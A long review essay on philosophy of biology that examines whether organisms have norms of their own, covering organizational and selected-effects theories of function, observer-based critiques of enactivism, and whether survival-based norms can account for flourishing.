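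*The Challenge of Normativity* finds the autogen too limited. An autogen can hold itself together and rebuild itself, but it does not move towards better conditions or distinguish small differences, whereas the bead trees change shape, get round obstacles and find charge. The paper also asks why the autogen's parts are arranged in a way that preserves it. Deacon answers that, among many chance combinations of molecules, those that could rebuild themselves became more common. The paper accepts this as an explanation of where autogens might come from, but not as evidence that an autogen responds to what is good for it.

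### Stand-ins for value

*The Challenge of Normativity* combines what its authors like in the three models. They suggest that an organism doesn't have to detect its whole normative field, which in a real cell would depend on a huge number of variables. It can follow a simpler variable, which they call a proxy for value, that usually leads it in the same direction. Food is such a proxy in Barandiaran and Egbert's model, and entropy production may be one for the beads. Following a proxy counts as following a norm only if the tendency to do so belongs to the processes that make the organism an individual, and variables within the organism's own control direct that tendency.

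The proposal has a good deal in its favour. It requires only abilities that bacteria have, and it explains mistakes. A bacterium that swims towards saccharine is following a stand-in for food in a case where the stand-in is present but food is not. The proposal also lets researchers compare stand-ins, as Egbert in effect did. The rate at which A was changing was a better guide to survival than the level of food, which was a better guide than the level of A.

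But it isn't clear how much control the organism must have. *E. coli* builds its own receptors, so in one sense its metabolism directs its response to sugar. If that is enough, nearly every bacterium qualifies, including those that steer "blindly" once their receptors are in place. If metabolism must influence steering from moment to moment, the cells in the 2010 model come closer to qualifying, but a bacterium that relies on receptors alone does not qualify.

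The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the authors' own standard that an organism must act as it does *because* that is better for it. A bacterium that follows a stand-in for value turns because the sugar is increasing, not because turning is good for it. It would turn the same way if the sugar were poisoned. The authors reply that when an organism's self-producing processes direct the response, the organism itself makes the gradient a stand-in for value. Yet this doesn't explain why the organism follows a gradient that helps it rather than one that harms it. In the simulations, the researchers set up the match between gradient and benefit. In real bacteria, the obvious explanation is that those with a bad match died out, but the authors hold that this kind of explanation is not enough.

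## Do norms come from present organization or from evolutionary history?

Many philosophers of biology think that natural selection explains how organisms came to have useful parts and also determines what those parts are supposed to do. Others hold that the way an organism works now determines this. Both sides usually use the heart as an example. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping seems to be what it is for.

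### Functions from the past

According to the selected-effects theory, a part's function is whatever natural selection recently favoured it for doing. The philosopher Justin Garson, a defender of the theory, uses the example of zebra stripes. Biting flies avoid landing on striped surfaces, so striped zebras left more offspring than plain ones, which is part of why zebras have stripes today. Similarly, hearts are for pumping because pumping, unlike the noise hearts make, helped keep past animals alive.

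The theory also explains how a part can malfunction. Garson holds that whether a heart *has* a function depends entirely on its history, while whether it can *perform* that function depends on its present state. A heart too deformed ever to beat still has the function of pumping, because of what earlier hearts did. Garson thinks functions are as much a part of nature as gravity or mass and don't depend on an observer, so he rejects the "as-if" view of purpose as firmly as the later Varela did. But he calls functions "normative" only in the sense that a part can fail to perform them.

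Critics object that on this theory a heart's function does not depend on what the heart is doing now. Barandiaran (2025), in *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, adds that a new trait can't have a function until selection has acted on it, even if it helps the organism from the start. Defenders can reply that the new trait is useful but has no function yet. This reply is consistent, but it suggests that what is good for an organism may be a separate question from what its parts are for.

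### Functions from the present

The psychologist and philosopher Mark Bickhard bases norms on a difference in how things persist. In *Inter- and En- activism* (2016), he explains that an atom holds together until something hits it hard enough to break it, and it lasts just as well in isolation. A candle flame lasts only while it has fuel and oxygen, and it helps supply both, since its heat vaporizes the wax and draws in fresh air. Bickhard calls such a process self-maintaining, and he counts whatever helps keep it going as functional for it.

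When the wax runs out, the flame has no other way to continue. A bacterium in a sugar gradient can switch between swimming and tumbling as conditions change. Bickhard therefore calls it *recursively* self-maintaining, meaning that it maintains its ability to maintain itself.

In 2002 Bickhard and Wayne Christensen applied this approach to the parts of organisms, and argued that a part has its function because other processes in the system need what it does. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, turned the idea into a definition with three conditions:

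1. The part contributes to maintaining the system's organization.
2. That organization produces and maintains the part.
3. The system makes several distinct structures, which contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

The heart meets all three conditions. It keeps blood moving to the body's cells, the body builds and nourishes it, and the body also makes other organs, such as lungs and kidneys. If the heart stopped pumping, the body would die and the heart with it, so the heart is still there partly because it pumps. This explanation concerns the present heart, not its ancestors. Oxygen meets the first condition but not the second, so Mossio and colleagues call it useful rather than functional. The idling car engine also fails the second condition, because it doesn't make its own spark plugs.

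Mossio and colleagues allow that, under this definition, the heart's noise might have a secondary function, because doctors listen to hearts and treat what they find, which keeps some people alive. They reserve "primary function" for what a part contributes to the most basic organization that produces and maintains it, which for the heart is pumping.

### Flames and storms

Garson (2017), in *Against Organizational Functions*, objects that organizational theorists find functions in too many places, and argues that three attempts to avoid this problem have failed. His own theory has a similar problem. He extends it to things that don't reproduce, such as neurons that outlast other neurons because of what they do, and critics point out that hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones. Nobody thinks the rocks' hardness is *for* resisting erosion. Garson answers that selection has to take place within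 a population.

Mossio and colleagues use their third condition to exclude flames and hurricanes. A flame contains many chemicals, but together they produce a single structure, so none makes a separate contribution that could be called a function. This argument is less convincing for hurricanes. A mature hurricane has a calm eye, a ring of rising cloud around it and a layer of air flowing out at the top. These seem to be distinct structures that the storm makes and that help sustain it in different ways.

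Even if the third condition excludes storms, they still have norms on this account, because Mossio and colleagues require the condition only for functions. They think circular self-maintenance is enough for norms, because a self-maintaining system "must" behave in a certain way or cease to exist, and they explicitly say that flames and hurricanes maintain themselves in this way. So the flame on the wick has a norm but no functional parts, and it is still hard to see why a draught isn't bad for it.

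An organizational theorist could avoid this by making Bickhard's switching a condition for having norms, much as Thompson did with adaptivity. Bickhard doesn't require this, since he counts the flame's contributions to its own stability as functional. The stricter rule gives more believable results, but the theorist would have to explain why a system's needs become norms only when it has more than one way of meeting them.

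### A heart that has stopped

A heart in cardiac arrest contributes nothing to the body, so it seems to have no function under the first condition, and a part without a function can't malfunction. The selected-effects theory doesn't have this problem because it bases a heart's function on what past hearts did, which the arrest doesn't change.

Mossio and colleagues reply that their definition applies to types of parts. Pumping is the function of hearts in human bodies, so a heart that doesn't pump is dysfunctional if a body still maintains it. This gives the right result, but the standard now comes partly from other people's bodies, which weakens the claim that an organism's norms come from its own organization.

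Moreno and Mossio later looked for the standard within the individual. In their example, which Barandiaran quotes, an animal is in danger and its nervous system prepares it to run. The heart pumps harder, but a coronary artery can't widen enough to match. The artery works well enough for a body at rest, but on their account it malfunctions because it can't make the change that the nervous system has set off. Barandiaran objects that this account leaves out ordinary malfunctions, such as the artery narrowing while the animal is resting or the nervous system failing to respond to the danger.

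Barandiaran's solution uses the normative field, the map he developed with Egbert of the changes a system needs to survive. To find the norm for the heart, he excludes the heart's own activity and determines what the rest of the body needs. The brain and kidneys need blood at a certain rate whether or not the heart supplies it, so even a stopped heart can fail to meet the norm.

He distinguishes three kinds of failure. Suppose a woman's heart is pumping only 2 litres a minute after an accident, and she will live only if this figure rises by at least 0.5 every minute until she is out of danger. If it rises by 0.2 every minute, her heart is *subfunctional*, because its output is changing in the right direction but too slowly. If the figure falls, or goes up and down at random, her heart is *malfunctional*. If her heart has stopped, it is *nonfunctional*.

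The classification has some odd results. If the woman's heart kept pumping exactly 2 litres a minute, it would seem to count as nonfunctional too, because it would do nothing to bring about the change she needs, even though it would be keeping her alive for the moment. Barandiaran also defines the normative field only for states from which the system can still recover. Once the woman is past saving but not yet dead, the field no longer sets a norm for her heart, so its failure would not count as a failure, though a doctor would probably still call it one. Even so, Barandiaran can answer the original objection, because the stopped heart of a woman who could still recover fails by a standard that comes from her own body.

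It is harder to explain why a part counts as failing when another part makes up for it. If one kidney is damaged, the other grows and does more of the work, and the blood stays clean. Barandiaran replies that the overworked kidney may eventually scar, so the body depended on having two. He also points to the blood vessels that serve the damaged kidney. But if the healthy kidney could do all the work for a lifetime without harm, the vessels would show only that the body has room for two kidneys. The selected-effects theorist can simply say that the damaged kidney no longer does what past kidneys were favoured for doing.

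### Does the organizational account depend on history?

Sperm doesn't help to keep the animal that produces it alive, so it fails the first condition. Mossio and colleagues accept that it has no function for the individual. The same seems to be true of the calls that greylag geese use to stop their young from trying to fly too early. In *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*, Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011) therefore treat parent and offspring as a larger self-maintaining system, which sperm helps to maintain.

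In 2016 Artiga and Martínez argued in *The Organizational Account of Function is an Etiological Account of Function* that this makes function depend on evolutionary history again. ("Etiological" means that a thing's causal history determines its function.) Their example is a donkey's semen, which did not help to produce itself. It exists because the semen of earlier donkeys led to this donkey's birth, so its function depends on what earlier semen did. Artiga and Martínez say that keeping the causal loop within a single thing would require treating all the semen in a line of donkeys as one scattered object.

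They then extend the argument to hearts. Donkey hearts have also kept the lineage going, and it has continued to produce them. If the function of semen depends on the whole lineage, they ask, why should a heart's function depend on a single donkey?

This last step has a fairly good answer. A donkey's heart helps maintain the donkey, and the donkey maintains its heart, so the loop is complete within one animal. Semen isn't part of such a loop because it doesn't help maintain the donkey that produces it. An organizational theorist can therefore accept the argument about semen without accepting it about hearts. This concession matters little in the debate over norms, because enactivists want to know what is good for the individual organism, and a donkey can live without producing semen.

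The past still matters somewhat, since the heart exists now partly because it was pumping a minute ago. But this is the history of a single animal and does not involve natural selection.

### A dog with no ancestors

The difference between the two accounts is clearest in an imaginary case. Suppose that molecules in a swamp form, by chance, an exact copy of a living dog. The copy has no parents, and natural selection never favoured any part of it. It breathes and runs just like the original. An hour later, both dogs' hearts stop.

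On the selected-effects theory, only the original dog's heart has failed to perform its function, because the copy's heart never had one. Bickhard argues instead that history explains how a system came to exist but has "no relevance" to whether it has normative functions. Barandiaran's approach also treats the dogs alike, since the copy's brain needs blood as much as the original's does. The 2009 definition doesn't quite fit the copy, because its body didn't produce its heart. But the body maintains the heart from the first beat, so any delay before the heart has a function is short.

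Most people will probably feel that the two dogs are in the same trouble. A defender of the historical account can reply that such feelings are poor evidence about functions. Garson offers his theory as a definition of what functions are in nature, like the definition of water as H2O, not an analysis of what people have in mind when they use the word. He compares having a function to being igneous. An exact copy of a piece of granite wouldn't be igneous if it had never been molten.

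This seems a reasonable defence of a theory of *functions*, but it works less well for a theory of what is good or bad for an animal. Cardiac arrest starves the copy's brain of oxygen just as it does the original's, and it would be strange if the copy's lack of evolutionary history made this harmless. The historical theorist can accept that the arrest is bad for the copy while denying that its heart has a function, but then the badness must come from something other than selection.

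Salmon that die after spawning also show that the two kinds of norm can differ. Selection favoured the spawning journey because it produces offspring, so a salmon's muscles can fulfil their evolutionary function while taking the salmon to its death.

If norms come only from selection, they don't depend on an observer, but they do depend on history. A bacterium would have norms because of what happened to its ancestors, whereas the later Varela thought it has them because it keeps itself going. The first living cells would have had no norms, since selection had not yet acted on anything like them. If norms come from present organization, any system organized in the right way has them, whatever its origin. Saborido and Moreno, writing in 2015 about health and malfunction, even say that life itself implies norms that "instantiate objective values".

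The copied dog gives the organizational account some support, but only if we assume that cardiac arrest is bad for the ordinary dog. Few people would deny that, partly because dogs can suffer. The case of a bacterium that formed by chance and then starved is much less clear. Someone who doubts that starvation is bad for ordinary bacteria has no reason to think it is bad for this one.

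## 2011 to 2026: the case that the observer still supplies the norms

Some theories derive an organism's norms from natural selection and others from its present organization, but both hold that the organism has those norms whether or not anyone is watching. Since 2010 critics have attacked this shared assumption, and with it Varela's later view. Some revive the position Maturana took in the 1970s, while others start from the philosophy of language or computer science.

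### Maturana against the new reading

Froese and Stewart (2010), in *Life After Ashby*, reported a growing consensus that autopoiesis, as Maturana and Varela first defined it, is necessary but not sufficient for life. Critics had found that the definition left out norms and history, among other things, and Froese and Stewart added that it failed requirements drawn from phenomenology. Maturana published a reply in 2011. His earlier writings, which Villalobos and Ward (2015) contrast with those of the enactive school in *Living Systems*, already contain two reasons to resist revising the definition.

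One argument concerns self-determination. Thompson contrasts a living cell, which determines its own behaviour, with a cash machine, which people control from outside. Maturana thought that every physical system, alive or not, determines what happens in it. Pressing a button on a tape recorder triggers the music but doesn't specify it, since the same press on a washing machine would start a wash. Likewise, sugar triggers a change in a bacterium, but the bacterium's structure determines which change occurs. If self-determination means only this, tape recorders have it too, so it can't be the source of an organism's norms.

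The other reason concerns closure. An animal's sensing and movement depend on each other, forming a loop that runs through its surroundings. Maturana thought that a living system, as it operates, cannot distinguish inside from outside, and he concluded in 2003 that "the environment exists only for an observer". On this view, nothing in the water can matter to the bacterium, because no outside exists for the bacterium.

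Enactivists have fairly good answers to both points. They can grant that a tape recorder's structure determines what happens when someone presses the button, but add that a cell makes and maintains its own structure, while a recorder does neither. On closure, they can reply that a distinction can exist even if the system cannot draw it. Villalobos and Ward say that Maturana's claim is about how sensing and moving work together, not about physical boundaries. A cell's membrane still keeps its enzymes in, and in 1972 Maturana and Varela had held that a cell's own operations determine where it ends.

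Maturana's point that the observer supplies the norms still has some force. The membrane makes it a fact that sugar comes from outside and sustains what is inside. But that fact isn't enough to make sugar a concern for the cell itself, particularly if the cell can't tell sugar from saccharine or itself from the water around it.

### A circle has no direction

Villalobos and Ward build a more general argument on the loop. A circle, unlike an arrow, has no beginning and doesn't point anywhere, so if sensing and moving form a circle, the rest isn't aimed at any one part. They suggest that people think otherwise because an observer of an animal is located in the gap between its movements and its sensations. She calls that gap the environment and naturally sees the animal's activity as directed at it. They compare this to saying that an object is approaching, which depends on where someone measures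 from.

Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward expect enactivists to answer that a bacterium's body makes it interact with some features of the water and not others, and that this is why sucrose becomes food. But many things are selective in this way. Hot water in a mug takes up material from tea leaves but not from the bag. A chair changes shape in response to a sitter's weight but not their hair colour. A candle flame depends on oxygen but not on argon. None of these things has a point of view. If neither closure nor selectivity gives a system purposes, Villalobos and Ward say, enactivists need to explain why the two together should.

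This is a fair criticism of the passages Villalobos and Ward quote from Thompson, where he moves quickly from closed loops to a meaningful world. But they explicitly leave aside adaptivity, which provides the best reply. A loop with no first step can still favour some outcomes over others. The cell that turns when its energy store falls to 2 units has such a loop, which carries it from the shade into the light but never back. The comparison with approaching objects also helps the enactivist more than Villalobos and Ward. Whether a car is approaching depends on the reference point, but if the reference point is a wall, the driver can't make the gap grow by describing it differently. Enactivists have a reference point that nobody chose, namely the state in which the loop ceases to exist.

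A process can still have a direction without having a purpose. A marble released anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom, but the bottom isn't good for the marble. The enactivist has to say that the cell is different because the state it reaches keeps it in existence. This partly meets the demand for an explanation, because it identifies what the cell could lose and what the cell does about it. But it gives no reason to count the loss as bad, and on that point Villalobos and Ward's case is no weaker than before.

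### The charge of anthropomorphism

*Lived Experience and Cognitive Science* (Villalobos and Ward, 2016) traces the enactivists' confidence to Jonas. He reasoned that since people are living things and feel concern for their own survival, all living things have at least the beginnings of such concern. Villalobos and Ward call this anthropomorphism, the error of reading human features into things that lack them, and they say Jonas knew his project rested on an anthropomorphic assumption. They think this reasoning breaks a basic rule of scientific method against positing unexplained purposes in nature.

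As an inference, it is certainly weak. People are living things that see, hear and feel embarrassed, but no one concludes from this that bacteria do too. For the inference to work, felt concern would have to come from something people share with bacteria, such as self-production, rather than something bacteria lack, such as a brain. Jonas's readers can't establish that by looking inward, because they can notice their concern this way but not what causes it.

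Villalobos and Ward argue that enactivists can either stop inferring from human experience that all organisms have experience, or describe a kind of science that permits the inference. They also argue that the inference is unnecessary, because Maturana's theory can accommodate human experience without attributing experience to bacteria.

Several commentaries printed with the article disagree about which way to go. *Modern Anthropomorphism and Phenomenological Method* takes the second way, proposing a "modern anthropomorphism" that would be compatible with the variety of methods in today's life sciences. *Sweeping Anthropomorphism Under the MAT* objects that the word "anthropomorphism" is ambiguous and that Villalobos and Ward's own position is open to the same accusation. The word does cover different things. A biologist who says that bacteria "swim" borrows a word from human life without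 supposing that they have arms, whereas one who says that they are anxious attributes to them something they probably lack. Only the second is a mistake, and "concern" could be used in either way.

Some defenders of Jonas deny that he made an inference. On their reading, people recognize that others are alive by encountering them directly, and acquire a sense of their own inner life through those encounters, rather than starting with private knowledge of it and guessing at everyone else's. This is plausible for a baby and its mother, but much less so for a bacterium, which people don't encounter in that way. Under a microscope, a bacterium looks purposeful in much the same way as some simple chemical droplets do.

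The best reply is in *Phenomenological Teleology and Human Interactivity*, which insists that enactivism tries to give its claims about purpose a rigorous scientific justification. If enactivism succeeds, it doesn't matter that the idea first came from human experience, just as it doesn't matter to chemists that Kekulé said he got the idea of the benzene ring from a dream. The definitions of closure, precariousness and adaptivity don't mention feelings, so enactivists can give up the inference from human experience and keep all three. But Weber and Varela relied on that experience to move from self-maintenance to self-affirmation. Without it, enactivists need another reason to think that keeping itself going gives an organism a stake in continuing to exist.

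### Being right and seeming right

Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo (2015), in *Enactivism, action and normativity*, raise a different objection, based on Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of what it is to follow a rule. They accept, at least for the sake of argument, everything that enactivists say about how organisms regulate themselves, but deny that any of it amounts to a norm.

In one of Wittgenstein's examples, a pupil who has learned to add gets every answer right while the numbers are small, but says that 1000 plus 2 is 1004. He thought the rule was to add 2 up to 1000 and then 4, with a bigger step after each further thousand, and his version fits every example he has seen. If following a rule only meant acting on one's own interpretation of it, the pupil would be right. Everybody else would be right too, whatever they did, because any series of actions fits some interpretation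 of the rule, and the words "right" and "wrong" would then have no use.

Heras-Escribano and colleagues think that sense-making doesn't give a bacterium norms. On the sense-making account, each organism gives its surroundings a meaning of its own, and a response is correct if it helps to keep the organism stable. They see no room here for a difference between what is right and what merely seems right to the organism, and they think a norm requires that difference. They add that a creature can break a norm only if it is able to realize that it has made a mistake. On their view, a two-year-old who repeats a swear word has broken no rule, because she doesn't know that there was anything better to say.

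In their view, people learn that they can be wrong by belonging to a community that corrects them, and after that they can manage alone. Robinson Crusoe can name the trees on his island and use the names consistently, and a woman tired of spilling milk can find a better way to hold the carton with nobody there to approve it. They read Wittgenstein as ruling out a rule that only one person *could* understand. They conclude that norms are social, and that a lone bacterium has none.

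Enactivists reply that the standard is whether a substance feeds the bacterium, not how the bacterium responds to it. This fits Barandiaran and Egbert's distinction between establishing a norm and following one. A bacterium that swims towards saccharine treats it like sugar, so the saccharine seems right in the only sense available to a bacterium. But the bacterium is mistaken, because saccharine gives it no food. A community would make no difference in this case, since saccharine wouldn't feed the bacteria even if every one in the pond made the same mistake.

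The pupil's case is different, because he could go on saying 1004 for years and stay healthy. Heras-Escribano and colleagues are right that nothing about self-maintenance makes 1002 the correct answer. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to derive all human norms from biological ones, but not for the claim that sugar is good for a bacterium.

Their remaining demand is that the creature should be able to notice its own errors. The turning cell reverses a fall in its energy store, but it does not know that it was in the wrong place. The demand seems right for rules and blame, but too strict for benefit and harm, since a cold room is bad for a newborn baby who has never been corrected about anything. Enactivists can therefore keep their view if by "norm" they mean only that some things are better for an organism than others. They should then be careful with phrases such as "following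 its own norms", which overstate the cell's resemblance to Crusoe.

### Do normative statements describe anything?

One of the three critics, de Pinedo García, later changed his mind about bacteria. In *Ecological Psychology and Enactivism* (2020), he reads Wittgenstein as allowing that an agent's action can accord with a rule even if the agent belongs to no community, as long as another agent in a similar position could act in a similar way to get closer to its goals. He withdraws the earlier criticism and agrees with enactivists that an organism's norms can't result from judgements that observers make on its behalf. He points out that a frog that catches no flies will die, even in a forest where nobody can see her.

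But he does not think that enactivists have discovered a fact about frogs, because in his view normative statements do something other than describe. Saying that one pond is better for a frog than another is different from saying that it contains more of a certain protein, even if the protein is what makes it better. He draws on an argument that the English philosopher G. E. Moore published in 1903. If someone tells you that a thing is pleasant, you can still sensibly ask whether it is good, but you can't sensibly ask that if they have told you it is good, so "good" and "pleasant" don't mean the same thing. De Pinedo García concludes that people use words like "good" to make sense of what an agent does and to evaluate it, not to refer to a special property that it has.

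He is just as opposed to the idea that the frog's norms are a convenient fiction, partly for ethical reasons. He worries that if people let their treatment of living things depend on whether scientists find "normative facts", they may feel entitled to treat frogs as mere things when scientists find none.

An enactivist can accept much of this. Moore's argument shows that two words differ in meaning, but they may still pick out the same thing. A child can know that there is water in a glass and still wonder whether there is any H2O in it. De Pinedo García himself says that several concepts can apply to one property. So "flies are good for the frog" might be an evaluative way of describing how flies keep her alive.

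His account also supports enactivists more than he intends. He writes that people judge the frog's hunting as better or worse *because* she cares about catching flies, not the other way round. Her caring therefore comes before anyone's judgement, and it looks very much like a fact about the frog. He resists this conclusion because he fears that once people treat caring as a fact, someone will try to reduce it to physics and then do away with it. That fear may be justified, but it gives no reason to think that her caring isn't a fact.

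### Agency and the choice of a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, working from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies systems that learn by trial and error to obtain a reward. They rearrange the conditions for agency in *Defining Agency*, the 2009 paper by Barandiaran and colleagues, into four. An agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts what it does to reach that goal. They argue that for each of these conditions, nobody can tell whether a system meets it without first making a choice that the system doesn't dictate. They call the four choices a reference frame.

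The boundary between a system and its surroundings depends on where someone draws it. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings depending on what the person is doing with it. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables someone includes in a causal model, so it may qualify as an agent under one list of variables and not under another. Whether it adapts depends on what counts as a change. A program that looks up the action for each input in a fixed table adapts if it only has to change its actions when the inputs change, but not if the table itself has to change.

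Goals are the most important case here. A broken thermostat that always outputs "20 degrees" can be said to have the goal of setting the room to 20, and a rock can be said to have the goal of rolling downhill. A well-known result about rewards shows that an observer who tries to infer a system's reward from its behaviour can never rule out a reward of zero for everything, because every action would then be equally good and any behaviour would fit. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't reveal a goal, and the observer has to add some principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.

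Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical. They give no formal definition of a reference frame and no proof that agency depends on one, and they leave open how to choose between frames.

Enactivists reply that Abel and colleagues left something out when they rearranged the conditions. *Defining Agency* required an agent to define *itself* as an individual and to regulate its behaviour by norms of *its own*, whereas Abel and colleagues require only a boundary and a goal. The test of operational closure excludes the stick however skilfully the person uses it, because it would lie in the grass for years without her and no process in her body produces or repairs it. The result about rewards does not affect enactivists much, because they don't infer an organism's norms from its behaviour. If a bacterium swims towards a poison, its behaviour is consistent with wanting the poison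 or with wanting nothing, but the poison kills it in either case.

Barandiaran and colleagues had already conceded that the person building the model makes some of the choices. Measures of value based on survival are a good test of how far those choices extend, because they seem to leave little to opinion. Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert proposed one such measure in 2018, defining meaningful information by its causal effect on a system's survival.

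An invented example shows what someone who uses a measure of this kind still has to decide. A pond has a lit side and a shaded side. Each cell takes one reading of where the light is, swims there at once, and stays. In the light it gains energy. In the shade it loses 1 unit an hour, and it dies when it has none left. To find out what the readings are worth, a researcher replaces them with random ones, so that on average half the cells end up in the shade, and compares the chances of being alive after a time $\tau$:

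$$V=P(\text{alive at }\tau \mid \text{true readings})-P(\text{alive at }\tau \mid \text{random readings})$$

The result depends on what she chooses to measure. In the last row, she counts a colony as alive as long as one of its cells is.

| System | Energy at the start | Time span | Value of the readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cell | 4 units | 2 hours | 0 |
| One cell | 4 units | 6 hours | 0.5 |
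| One cell | 10 units | 6 hours | 0 |
| Colony of ten cells | 4 units each | 6 hours | About 0.001 |

The same readings in the same pond can have a great deal of value or almost none, depending on the boundary, the time span and the starting conditions. The table supports the conclusion that somebody has to choose a description. It does not support the further conclusion, which a critic might draw, that the value exists only in the researcher's description. Once the researcher has asked about one cell with 4 units over six hours, the answer is 0.5 because of how fast cells use energy, and no choice of hers will keep a cell alive for six hours in the shade on 4 units.

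The same is true in physics, where the phrase "reference frame" comes from. A passenger sitting on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Someone has to choose a frame before stating her speed, but both statements are factual, and a collision between two trains occurs in every frame.

The researcher made a different kind of choice when she scored the cells in the pond by whether they stayed alive. The formula would have worked just as well if she had scored them by how many offspring they left or how much heat they gave off, so the mathematics doesn't make survival the measure of success. Enactivists say that the cell itself makes survival count by continually rebuilding itself, but Weber and Varela never justified that step. Someone who thinks the observer supplies the norms can therefore accept that what keeps a cell alive, and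 how badly the cell needs it, are plain facts, while still maintaining that a person has to decide that staying alive is success.

### Purposes and the mathematics of dynamical systems

Enactivists have their own version of this disagreement. According to *Beyond Control* (2026), some see purposiveness as the core of the approach, while others see purposes as a "pre-scientific crutch". The latter group expects mathematical analysis of organisms as dynamical systems (sets of variables that change according to equations) to eventually replace all talk of purposes.

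Barandiaran and Egbert's model of a metabolism gives some idea of what that would involve. With food at 1.4, the cell's level of the self-producing substance A ends up at either 7.57 or zero, which is death. Both levels have the same status in the equation. If anything, death is the more stable of the two, because a big enough loss of A would push a living cell past the tipping point, whereas nothing in the equation brings A back once it has all gone. So if a system's goal were the state it settles into, dying would be as good a candidate for the cell's goal as living.

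This suits people who want to do without purposes, because the equation predicts everything the cell will do. A biologist who calls 7.57 success and zero failure adds nothing to the prediction. Maturana and Varela made the same point about purpose in 1972.

Their opponents can answer that the equation leaves out something real. At 7.57 there is a cell, but at zero there is nothing left for the number to describe. The equation still includes A as a variable after the last molecule has decayed, so it represents the end of the system as another change within it. This is a real limitation, and it suggests that understanding organisms requires knowing more than where their variables are heading. However, an equation for the size of a melting ice cube has the same limitation. Ice cubes have no purposes, so the limitation does not show that the equation for the cell leaves any out.

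## 2010 to 2026: can norms of survival account for flourishing?

Even if the critics are wrong and staying alive is good for an organism, it is hard to see how the conditions of survival alone could make one way of staying alive better than another. A well-fed dog chasing a ball and a well-fed dog asleep in a kennel are both staying alive, but most people would say that the first is having the better afternoon. Barrett built a dilemma on this problem, first in 2014 and then in a 2017 journal article.

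### Barrett's dilemma

When enactivists define norms precisely, they count states that threaten an individual's existence as bad and treat all others as equal, as in the 1991 account of evolution. Barrett doubts that such norms can explain creativity or enjoyment.

Barrett also argues that Di Paolo's definitions make growth a matter of luck. A man who breaks his right wrist might learn to write with his left hand and end up able to use both. On Barrett's reading of Di Paolo, the man's adaptive processes aimed only at restoring what he had lost, not at a new version of himself. Barrett would call his extra skill the result of "proscriptive normativity plus fortuitous change". According to Barrett, the definitions also have the odd consequence that whatever a safe animal does seems not to count as behaviour. This is presumably because behaviour has to be subject to a norm, and nothing inside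 the viable region is better or worse than anything else there.

The obvious remedy is to add norms that favour some viable states over others, but those norms need a source. A trainer or natural selection could set a standard for the dog, but an autonomous system's norms are supposed to come from its own organization. In enactive theory, that organization determines only what the system needs to go on existing. Norms with this source can't easily favour change either. *The Challenge of Normativity*, which Barrett co-wrote, points out that they all conserve an identity the individual already has. If a nurse longs to become a painter, the norms of her identity as a nurse don't favour the change.

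### Play, spawning and sacrifice

An enactivist can say that play is good for a young dog because it builds strength and skill that help the dog survive later, and this is probably true. But suppose an old dog with an untreatable cancer chases a ball on its last afternoon. The game can't help it survive and may shorten its life by an hour. If the game is still good for the dog, the game's value doesn't lie in survival.

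The salmon that dies after spawning is less of a problem for the enactivist, who can accept that the journey upriver is a disaster by the norm of survival, since the fish could have lived another year at sea. The case shows that an animal's most strenuous effort can go against the only norm the theory gives it, but it doesn't show that spawning makes the salmon's own life go better.

People are harder to judge. A woman hides strangers from an occupying army, knowing that the soldiers will shoot her if they find out. Some would say that turning the strangers away would have been worse for her, given the kind of person she is. Others would say that she did the right thing even though it was very bad for her, and that this is why people admire her. The risk was good for *her* only on the first view, but on both views she acted out of concern for other people. *Irruption Theory* (2023) lists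 concern for others, along with life's tendency to go beyond itself, among the things that are difficult to explain with norms tied to self-production.

The old dog is therefore the clearest test, because few people would deny that the game is good for it.

### Habits that keep themselves going

One response is that a body can have more than one self. In their 2017 book *Sensorimotor Life*, Di Paolo, Thomas Buhrmann and Barandiaran argued that an animal's habits can form an identity of their own, in addition to its biological one.

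Barandiaran and Rama compare a habit to a riverbed, which channels the water that deepens it. Each time a woman cycles to work, she strengthens the nerve connections and muscles she uses for cycling. She also keeps her bicycle by the door. Both make her more likely to cycle tomorrow, but the habit would fade if she stopped for long enough. The habit is therefore precarious, somewhat like a cell, but she could lose it and stay healthy.

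Habits also support one another. In *Levels and Norm-Development*, Sepúlveda-Pedro (2020) explains that clusters of habits make up a "sensorimotor self" with its own norms, which may concern activities such as dancing that don't have to serve a biological need. So two people whose bodies are equally safe can differ in how well they meet their other norms. If someone sells a pianist's piano, she is no closer to death, but she can no longer do much of what she used to do every day.

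The theory can also explain mistakes that don't endanger anyone. In a well-known experiment, an infant repeatedly watches an adult hide a toy in one place, A, and finds it there. The adult then hides it in another place, B, in full view, but the infant still reaches for A. Barandiaran and Rama say the error lies in a failure of coordination between the infant's goals and its patterns of perception and action. This improves on a theory that recognizes only threats to life.

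However, Barrett had already objected to an earlier version of this proposal, and his objection still applies. He replied that each additional self values only its own stable persistence. If a man dances every Friday, his dancing habit survives whether he dances well or badly, so the theory gives him a reason to keep up the habit but not to dance better.

What sustains a habit may also harm the person who has it. Suppose a man plays slot machines every evening. If the arcade closed for six months, that would be bad for the habit and probably very good for him. Barandiaran and Rama reply that a single habit "resembles more a parasite than a proper subject", and that proper norms of behaviour arise only from a complex web of habits that depend on one another. On this view, the gambling is bad if it drives out cooking, football and visits to his brother, because it then undermines the web.

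But he might rebuild his life around the machines. He takes a job with early shifts so that he can be at the arcade by four, eats there, and befriends the other regulars. He is rich enough to afford his losses. Gambling now holds his other habits together, and giving it up would break up the web. If the web's survival sets the standard, he ought to keep gambling. A web of habits can therefore have the same fault as a single habit, and making it larger or more coherent doesn't guarantee that it is good for the person.

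*Irruption Theory* raises a different problem, that of explaining where new identities come from. A girl who steps onto a skateboard for the first time has no skateboarding habit to maintain. Once she skates every day, the habit can explain why she continues, but not why she began. Curiosity seems the natural explanation for her first attempt, but a theory based on self-maintenance has trouble explaining why trying something new should be good for her when everything she already does is going well.

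### Groups and divided bodies

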